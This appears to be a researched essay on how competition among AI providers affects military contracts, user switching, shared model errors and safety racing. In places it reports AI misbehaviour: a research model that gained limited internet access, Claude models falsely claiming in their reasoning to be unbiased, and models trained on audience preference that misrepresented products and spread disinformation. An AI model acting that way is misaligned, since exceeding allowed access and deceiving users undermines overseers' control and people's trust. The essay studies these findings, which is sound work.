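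The government has to prepare this leverage in advance. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a company without one cannot quickly replace a cleared supplier. Clearing several suppliers at once keeps the threat to leave believable. The department said in its May announcement that using many vendors would help it avoid lock-in, as Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes.

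A government could use the same power to demand more safeguards, for example by buying only from companies that publish their safety tests. In this case the government used it to remove two safeguards, and the public knows little about what replaced them. Senator Warren's office complains that the department has released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its new contracts.

### Users move the other way

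Some members of the public left OpenAI while the government was leaving Anthropic. The app-tracking company Sensor Tower (2026) found that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent in one day on 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its deal. Over the first four days, daily removals averaged 200 per cent more than in the previous month. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

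A 295 per cent rise means nearly four times as many removals, but the number of users lost depends on how many normally delete the app. If one user in 10,000 does so on a normal day, about four in 10,000 did so that Saturday. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and many people who downloaded Claude may have kept ChatGPT. Axios thought the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. By the summer ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, so any lasting loss was small relative to that total.

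OpenAI kept the military's business. At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Competition thus gave the government a way around Anthropic's limits and gave users a way to reward Anthropic for keeping them. The government needed only one company that would agree to its terms, and users who wanted a company that would refuse also needed only one. The department got AI without the two limits. Users who wanted nothing to do with military AI also got what they wanted, but those who hoped to keep AI out of surveillance or autonomous weapons did not, because the military still had other suppliers.

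### What it costs to move

Someone who uses a chatbot for occasional questions can switch providers in a few minutes, which is why the app figures could jump overnight. Switching takes longer for people who have built something on a model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it let business customers keep using the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after everyone else lost access.

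Early in March the Defense Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. On 10 September about a tenth of the classified work still hadn't moved, even though the government fully backed the order. Contractors' trade associations told the California court that partnerships had been frozen and that members had to re-engineer products with Claude built into them.

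Leaving a provider can also make work slower. One official told Vincent that Claude, paid for privately and used at home, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the official blamed the gap on missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than on the replacement models.

Switching costs weaken a customer's bargaining position even if the customer never moves. The firm in the earlier example values an AI service at 100 and, on the strategic account, pays 40 because a rival's offer would leave it with a gain of 60. If moving would cost the firm 15, the rival's offer is worth only 45 to it, and the provider can charge 55. If moving would cost more than 20, the offer is worth less than the 40 the firm would gain with no rival, so the price returns to 60, as it would be without one.

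Firms can do some of the work of switching ahead of time by using several providers at once. Most of the companies in CCIA's survey already used more than one family of models. A firm that runs a second model can move work to it quickly, though it has to maintain and test both, and CCIA's figures don't show how many firms could shift their most important work. The lack of a second model hurt the Defense Department, which had been using Claude for two years before it had a real alternative on its classified networks.

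### Staff who leave, and staff who are fired

AI companies also need skilled people, some of whom have left in protest. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, described a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports.

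On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Following his advice differs from an ordinary job change because it rules out most of the obvious employers. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic puts pressure on OpenAI but helps a company in the same race, while one who leaves the frontier altogether helps neither but gives up considerable salary and influence.

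Hirschman's warning about demanding customers applies at least as strongly to employees. If the people most worried about safety leave, those who remain are less likely to object to a hasty release, and the company can replace the leavers with people who worry less. On the other hand, staff who stay may lend their reputations to decisions they cannot change. The effect of leaving depends heavily on how many people go. One resignation removes one critic, but if so many people left that a company could not train or test its next model without them, it would have to bargain. Staff will lose some of that leverage if AI takes over more of the research.

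OpenAI tightened its procedures. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described new written safety arguments and a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. But OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. That incident would be enough to explain the changes, so they are weak evidence that the departures had much effect.

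Providers can also dismiss staff. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

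Some staff have spoken up without leaving. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Their employers were supplying AI to the department Anthropic was suing. The brief let the judges hear from people who build the technology and had no stake in Anthropic's contract, but it did not stop either company from selling to the military.

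### People and terms that exit does not reach

The two limits that Anthropic defended mostly protected people who have no contract to cancel, namely Americans whom the government might watch and anyone whom an autonomous weapon might kill. Deleting ChatGPT does not remove someone from any databases that a government agency searches with it. Americans can still vote or go to court over surveillance, but a foreigner in the path of a weapon has very little leverage. Similarly, a person refused a loan by a bank's model cannot make the bank use a different one.

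Leaving a provider also doesn't help against terms that every provider shares. A soldier or citizen who objects to the "any lawful use" rule gains nothing if the department moves from OpenAI to Google, because the rule applies to both. Coxon's complaint is likewise about both Anthropic and OpenAI, so customers who leave one over it may find the other no better. If rival models make the same mistakes, even customers who can switch freely can't avoid those mistakes by switching. To get rid of a term that all providers accept, people need a law against it or a new provider willing to do without it.

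## Do rival AI systems differ enough to give a real choice?

Customers can't avoid a fault that every provider's model shares by switching providers. But if the models have different faults, competition might serve users better than any one provider would, because the faults could cancel out.

An AI model is aligned with a user if it pursues what she wants. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that, under one condition, competition among misaligned providers can leave a user nearly as well off as a single perfectly aligned model would.

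### How opposite biases cancel

In their set-up, a user must choose an action but lacks some relevant facts, which the AI models know. Each provider cares which action she takes and designs its model to steer her accordingly. The user and each provider have a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good each action is for them in each possible state of the world.

The condition is about the whole market. There must be some weighted average of the providers' utilities that, after adding a constant, comes within a small error ε of the user's own utility. In symbols,

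|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*. Here *u* is the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities and *c* is the constant. The weights *w* add up to one, and none may be negative, so a provider with bad aims can't help by counting in reverse. Nobody needs to know the weights, which only have to exist.

Suppose a patient doesn't know which of two drugs suits her. Drug A is worth 0.6 to her and drug B 0.5. Provider 1 belongs to the maker of A and adds 0.2 to A's value, so it values A at 0.8 and B at 0.5. Provider 2 belongs to the maker of B and adds 0.2 to B's value, so it values A at 0.6 and B at 0.7. On average, the providers value A at 0.7 and B at 0.6, which is 0.1 more than each drug is worth to the patient. The constant removes that 0.1, so the condition holds exactly, even though provider 2 would rather she took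 the worse drug.

This helps her because bad advice doesn't last when one of the two providers gains by correcting it. If both models recommend B and she takes it, provider 1 gets 0.5. If provider 1's model instead gave her good advice and she could tell that it was good, she would take A and provider 1 would get 0.8.

Now suppose both providers add 0.2 to B, perhaps because the same company sponsors them. Both value A at 0.6 and B at 0.7, as does every weighted average of them, so no permitted weighting ranks A first. Neither provider gains by correcting the other. The best fit has an error, ε, of 0.1. The theorem guarantees the patient what a perfect adviser would get her minus 2ε, which is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. She would get 0.5 even from the worse drug, so the guarantee is useless to her. Adding more providers with the same bias would not change this.

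The general proof follows the same reasoning. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs, so none can gain by switching to the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. That switch therefore can't raise any weighted average of the providers' utilities. One such average is within ε of the user's utility, so the switch can't help her much either, and she must already be getting nearly the best available. The bound is 2ε because the average can differ from her utility by up to ε both before and after the switch.

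Providers in this model care only about what the user does and gain nothing from being chosen. Real companies also want her subscription, which gives them another reason to advise her well, provided she can recognise good advice.

Drugs are a favourable case because each drug has a single maker, so the companies are biased in different directions. Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all try to serve the user but err at random, so that their errors mostly cancel out when averaged over many providers. For a choice between two actions with two possible states of the world, their formula gives 254 providers to get ε down to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, far more than the eight frontier developers in the OECD's count. That number is sufficient but fewer might be enough, though the formula also assumes that the providers' errors are independent.

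### What the theorem asks of the user

The theorem has three versions. In the simplest, the user consults every model before she acts. She knows how each one behaves, draws exactly the right conclusions from its output and then takes her best action. If she could have learned which action is best from a perfectly aligned model, she ends up within 2ε of the result she would have got by using it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this requires implausibly difficult calculations from both users and providers.

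Another version of the theorem assumes a less calculating user. She honestly reports her current beliefs at every turn of the conversation, and she is more likely to choose actions she thinks are better but doesn't always choose the best. This version also requires her information and the models' to overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. Her shortfall is then 2ε, plus allowances for her imperfect choices and for whatever the conversation fails to convey. The second allowance can be enormous. By the formulas in the proof, getting her estimates for two actions within 0.1 of the truth nine times out of ten could take 60 trillion rounds of conversation in the worst case. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

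The remaining version is closest to ordinary life. The user tries all the models, then uses only the one that serves her best on average. She again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, with no assumption about how much such a model could teach her. A company that tests several models before signing a contract does something similar, and the rush from ChatGPT to Claude in February showed that some people will change models. But people often consult an AI because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to test which AI answers best.

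Providers also have to respond to one another, as Collina and colleagues show with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two defendants in three are guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defence always wants an acquittal, though each gains more when the verdict is right. Their utilities add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. But suppose each plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no other information would convict everyone. The defence calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half the guilty ones too, which makes the label just credible enough for the judge to acquit. The judge then gets two verdicts in three right, no more than if she had heard from neither adviser and convicted everyone.

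*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users who want different things. If each provider can offer every user her own version of its model, competition works for each user under a similar condition. If each provider must offer everybody the same model, there are equilibria in which the models tell users almost nothing useful. A provider may hold back information that would help everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. Adding one user with unusual preferences can also stop the result from holding for the others.

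Personalisation makes competition work best for a user, but it may also make it harder for her to switch providers, which this theory leaves out. To tailor a model to her, a provider has to know a good deal about her, and she may lose the benefit of that knowledge when she leaves.

### Can a mix of models match a person?

Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by looking for weighted combinations of different AIs' judgments that match a person's judgments more closely than any single AI's do.

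The moral judgment test used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, stood in for the person and was told to judge by common sense and gut feeling. Another model reworded that instruction 100 times to create 100 slightly different AI judges. The best weighted combination of these judges had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single judge. The film test used real people's average ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and again created 100 AI raters by rewording one instruction. The best combination cut the error by 71 per cent when the weights had to add up to one, and by 75 per cent when they only had to be non-negative.

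Much of the benefit came from weighting the raters. A plain average of the 100 film raters was worse than the best single rater, so a user who asks many models and averages their answers may gain nothing.

These results are encouraging about the arithmetic but are weak evidence about competing companies, because all 100 judges were the same model with different instructions. The results held up when the researchers gave the judges distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, but the underlying model was still the same. OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research surveys of Americans, is a better test. It includes answers from nine language models, which the researchers compared with those of 50 randomly chosen respondents in each of several surveys. A weighted combination of models consistently matched a respondent more closely than the best single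 model did, and the fit generally improved as the researchers added models. In the follow-up paper, some demographic groups were harder to match than others.

Even this test is weaker than the theorem requires. The theorem limits the error for every action and state that matters to the outcome, while the experiments report an average. A combination could match someone well on 95 questions out of 100 and badly on the five she cares about most. Survey answers are also a poor guide to a provider's aims, since a model's opinion about climate policy doesn't reveal what its maker wants users to buy.

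The researchers also simulated competition among up to six providers, using small tables of utilities that were either made up or based on films. The user never did worse than the theorem predicted and often did better. Adding a second provider usually improved the user's outcome significantly. If real markets behave like this, a few providers with opposed interests could help users more than dozens with the same interests.

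### Do models make the same mistakes?

Nominally separate AI systems form a monoculture when they behave alike and fail on the same cases. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Guessing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On a larger Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

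Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also had more of their errors in common, even when different companies had built them in different ways. The models in the study are now well behind the frontier. If the pattern has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

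Shared errors make a rival model less useful as a second opinion. When two models give different wrong answers, the user can tell that at least one is wrong, but a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when one model graded others. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

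Job applicants face a different problem, because they don't choose the model that screens their CV. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates whom good judges would also have rejected, since all the employers were filling the same job. But an applicant whom the models all rank too low can't escape the mistake by applying to more employers.

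In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had a correlation of 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models may have seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that consulting all three models is like consulting about 1.3 independent forecasters.

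These correlations are much weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because the errors on each question are all measured against the same outcome. If two people who know nothing write down random numbers between 0 and 1 for questions that turn out yes half the time, their forecasts are independent, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.75. Two forecasters who both correctly gave a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads would have errors with a correlation of 1. Spiro notes that correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so it doesn't show how correlated people's errors would have been on these questions.

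The direction of the models' errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They may have learned this bias from people, because the pattern of their errors across five topics closely resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, though five topics are too few to prove much. People were still the better source of advice here, since the Metaculus crowd's error was about half that of the best model by the usual measure of forecasting error.

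### How much agreement should we expect?

The main objection to the wider research on monoculture also concerns the baseline. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much independent models would agree. The objection comes from inside the field, since Nikhil Garg also worked on the Kim paper and Manish Raghavan helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture in 2021.

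Some wrong answers to exam questions are usually more tempting than others, but Kim and colleagues' baseline treats them all as equally tempting. Suppose one wrong answer attracts 70 per cent of the people who slip up and the other two attract 15 per cent each. Two people who make independent mistakes will then pick the same wrong answer about 54 per cent of the time, not far from the 60 per cent on Helm.

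Jo and colleagues re-analysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every answer option as an item to account for tempting wrong answers. Most of the apparent monoculture on Helm disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That doesn't prove the Helm models are independent, because the analysis estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all of them fail a question because they learned from the same mistaken web pages, the analysis counts the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training, the models looked unrelated. The similarity emerged only after they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough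 baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They conclude that the Helm data can't show whether the models are independent. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard they do find some monoculture, since the models clustered by who had made them and not by what they were good at.

If two rival models give the same wrong answer, switching between them doesn't help the user, whether the question was hard or the models' shared training data was bad. The cause matters more for fixing the problem. A new provider with different data could correct a mistake that came from shared data, but might do no better on a question that is simply hard.

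Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out how far shared mistakes can be reduced without new data. If three lenders' models each wrongly reject a particular applicant 10 per cent of the time, and do so independently, all three reject her only once in a thousand. If the models always fail together, applying to all three gives her no better chance than applying to one. When the mistakes come from chance in training, retraining on the same data can produce models that fail on different people. But if the data contain nobody like her, every model trained on them may reject her, and only more data will help. In a simple version of their example, a dataset with a 37 per cent chance of missing her group would have to be about 4.6 times as large to reduce that chance to 1 per cent. Lenders who all buy the same data may have no reason to pay for more, since the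 people it would help are too few to affect their overall accuracy.

### Do models offer the same ideas?

Even on tasks with no right answer, rival models' responses were more alike than people's in one study. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to seven models from different developers and to 102 people. They scored the difference between each pair of responses, with 0 meaning the same content. On a test that asked for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork, people's lists differed by 0.738 on average and the models' by 0.459. The models' responses were also more alike on tests that asked for a chain of associated words (0.534 against 0.835) and for ten unrelated words (0.665 against 0.819).

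Individually, the models were about as original as the people, so someone who uses only one would have no reason to notice how similar the models' answers are. Telling the models to be bold and offering them $200 for the top score raised their variety to 0.576, still well short of the human figure. On this test, five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another about as much as models from separate companies did (0.441 against 0.445). The models date from 2024, and listing uses for a fork is quite different from most people's work.

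In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for the best solutions to climate change, thousands of times in slightly different words. For eight families of open-weight models, they compared each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a predictor of text into a helpful assistant. Post-training narrowed the range of solutions, and it tended to do so in the same direction across the families. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large models after post-training than before it. Social and political change and alternative economic systems almost vanished from the answers. In answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and retraining became more common, while reform of landlords and pensions became less common.

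Cheaper models from leading developers mostly followed the same pattern, though they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, kept more of the original range. Post-training is meant to cause some narrowing, because raw models also produce nonsense and abuse, and renewable energy may come up often because it is a good answer. But a citizen who asks several assistants how to address homelessness may get the same shortlist from all of them and assume it is complete.

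### Shared mistakes and shared aims

None of these studies of error directly tests the theorem's condition, which is about what providers want. Two drug companies with opposite aims could train their models on the same flawed medical trials. Competition would then make both companies give users all the information they had, some of it wrong. Conversely, two models could make different factual mistakes while both steered users towards spending more.

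Research on models' values is more relevant, and it finds more variety. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so everyday use would show less of it. The flattering description of Claude also calls for some caution, because several of the researchers work with Anthropic and a Claude model did the scoring.

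*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares one leading model from each of six developers and finds that they also respond differently when a user pushes for something that conflicts with their training. A model might refuse, comply while disavowing the answer, change the subject or suggest an alternative. A customer who dislikes how one model handles such requests can therefore switch to another that handles them differently.

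Some differences in values are hard for customers to see. *Value Leakage* (2026) shows that models' preferences, including one for the company that made them, affect the information they give, often without the user being told. On a task requiring rough numerical estimates, Claude models falsely claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased, while Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, explained how their values had affected the answer.

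Competition could cancel a model's bias toward its own maker, because each model favours a different company, like the two drug makers who each promote their own drug. But all three versions of the theorem require users to know, or be able to find out, how good each model's advice is for them, and a hidden bias makes that harder. The narrowing of climate solutions is more like the case where both providers favour drug B, because if every model leaves out the same option, no weighting of the models will restore it.

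Providers probably share at least one important interest, because they all earn more when people use more AI. Suppose an insurer asks several models whether to replace its claims clerks with AI. Each provider might want the insurer to choose that provider's model, and those preferences could cancel out. But every provider gains more from a yes than from a no, so averaging their preferences would not remove the bias towards replacement. Even if that bias did cancel out, the theorem would guarantee good advice only for the insurer, which is the user, and not for the clerks.

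## Does competition make AI companies weaken their safeguards?

AI providers all gain when people use more AI, but each wants them to use its own. A company that spends three months testing a new model gives its rivals three months to sell theirs, which creates pressure to test less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. The model is old and very simplified, but useful for working out when an extra competitor adds to the danger.

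### A race in which safety costs speed

In this model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so every precaution lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety.

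Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but if μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by taking more risk.

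Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens 1 time in *n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

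se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and five teams on 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. When more teams enter, each becomes less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what its AI would do if it won, but the benefit of being slightly faster stays the same.

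Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams in this formula. Halving enmity would remove the danger with two teams, but would still leave a 60 per cent chance of disaster with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams or merging them, as well as making agreements not to race.

### When an extra team makes the race safer

The result changes if each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. The most capable team always wins, and more capable teams can be more careful. With *e* at 1, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/*n*, up to a maximum of 1. Adding a team makes every team take more risk, but it also makes it more likely that at least one team is very capable and therefore careful. The first effect is stronger when μ is small and the second when μ is large.

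If every team's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. The leader cuts its safety level to the gap divided by *e*, which is just low enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by overtaking. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70 per cent chance of disaster. More teams usually mean a smaller gap at the top, and so less safety.

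The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the danger only in the middle row, and only when skill counts for much more than risk-taking. AI companies are probably closer to the bottom row, since public leaderboards let them compare their models with everyone else's. The leading company also changes often, so the gaps between the top companies are probably small. But companies can hide their unreleased models, which moves them somewhat closer to the middle row.

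The race model has only one winner, whereas in a market several AI companies sell models at once, and any of those models could cause harm. If five AI models each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10 per cent. On the other hand, the race model has no customers, so a team can't win business by being careful or lose future sales if people stop trusting it.

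*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) applies similar reasoning to safety tests. A developer that can guess when its rivals will release their next models has a soft deadline for its own, which limits the time for testing. In the paper's theoretical model, without outside evaluators, investment in tests for new dangers falls as AI becomes more capable and the rewards for developers grow. If that is right, companies would search least carefully for new dangers when they had the most reason to expect them. This prediction rests on assumptions about incentives and needs to be checked against what companies actually spend.

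### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the idea by analysing the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

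The data did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han made before the experiment. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict their choices.

They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to each other. In their fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, and those who were ahead took fewer, but this second result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices.

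These patterns fit the race model, in which teams match one another's cuts, but Fernández Domingos and Han found them after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Every player also had one opponent, so the results can't show whether five rivals are worse than one, or whether someone with no rival would have been more careful. The players had a selfish reason for caution because their unsafe choices endangered only themselves. AI companies can leave other people to bear some of the harm, so they may have less reason to be cautious.

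### When safety helps a company compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more favourable view of competition by considering firms that need to keep their customers. In the paper, one provider supplies a model to several firms, which adapt it and sell their own products. The firms might, for example, be travel agencies that offer customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation.

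Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider's training helps all the agencies, while an agency's own training helps only that agency but suits its needs better. The provider first chooses how much training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much training to add and how much to sell.

Accidents raise an agency's costs, so an agency with a safer chatbot can sell more and take business from its rivals. Because part of each agency's gain is its rivals' loss, competition leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This reverses the race model, in which safety slows a team down.

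Tsoy compares what competing firms do with what would be best for their joint profits, so this result doesn't by itself show how the number of firms affects safety. Suppose that firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the cost of avoidable accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, two firms would each aim for about 15 per cent more safety data than would maximise their joint profit, and five firms for about 53 per cent more. But each of the five would aim for about 17 per cent less than each of the two, because more competitors leave each firm with a smaller business to protect.

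Total investment can therefore fall when the number of firms grows from a few to several. It may rise again once there are many, because the provider's training then helps so many customers that doing more of it is worthwhile for the provider. With enough customers, the provider may do so much training that the customers do none themselves.

The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain for its share of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and gets half of what its customers gain, and that data useful to the provider carries over imperfectly to the customers' tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the formula). If customers also do some of their own training, the provider will collect only about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. The customers would be better off paying it to do more, but they negotiate fees separately, so none of them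 has a reason to pay for something that helps the others.

Most of Tsoy's analysis assumes a single provider, so it can't settle what competition among providers does. In a brief extension with several providers, customers pay lower fees because they have an alternative, but nobody's safety investment changes. The simplest version assigns customers to providers at random before the providers choose how much to invest, so a provider can't win customers by being safer. This excludes the main reason to hope that competition would help.

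Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can steadily reduce. A travel agency can use complaints about bad advice to fix its chatbot. A company whose model helped someone make a biological weapon might get no chance to correct the mistake, and most of the harm would fall on people who were never its customers.

Even for ordinary errors, companies in this model invest in safeguards because accidents cost them money. Higher fines would increase that investment but also make AI less profitable. Moving part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider would change nothing, because the provider would raise its fees to cover it. Customers have some protection even without fines because they can take their business elsewhere, but people the chatbot slanders have none unless the law makes the agency pay.

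### Training models to win people over

Customers can reward honesty only if they can recognise it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to AI models that learn from an audience's choices. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

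In each task, a model wrote two messages from the same product description, biography or article. Twenty simulated people, played by another model, read both messages and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the first model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. They used 1,024 items for training in each task and another 1,024 for testing, and used GPT-4o to check the results for deception and other faults.

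The second version generally won over audiences better. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault before and after that training.

| Task and fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
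| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Across both kinds of training, the faults became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest percentage increase was 189 per cent, in Qwen's social media disinformation, but even after that increase fewer than one post in twenty contained disinformation.

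The training also made the models more persuasive. In contests against their untrained versions, the trained Qwen won 57.5 per cent on social media and the trained Llama won 55.9 per cent in sales, where 50 per cent would be a tie. El and Zou checked the Llama sales result with real people, who preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

Deception and success usually rose together, but it isn't clear that deception won people over. Qwen barely improved at sales, winning 50.5 per cent of contests, yet it misrepresented products more often. Llama became better at attracting readers on social media while spreading less disinformation. A model may start exaggerating as a side effect of learning to sound enthusiastic.

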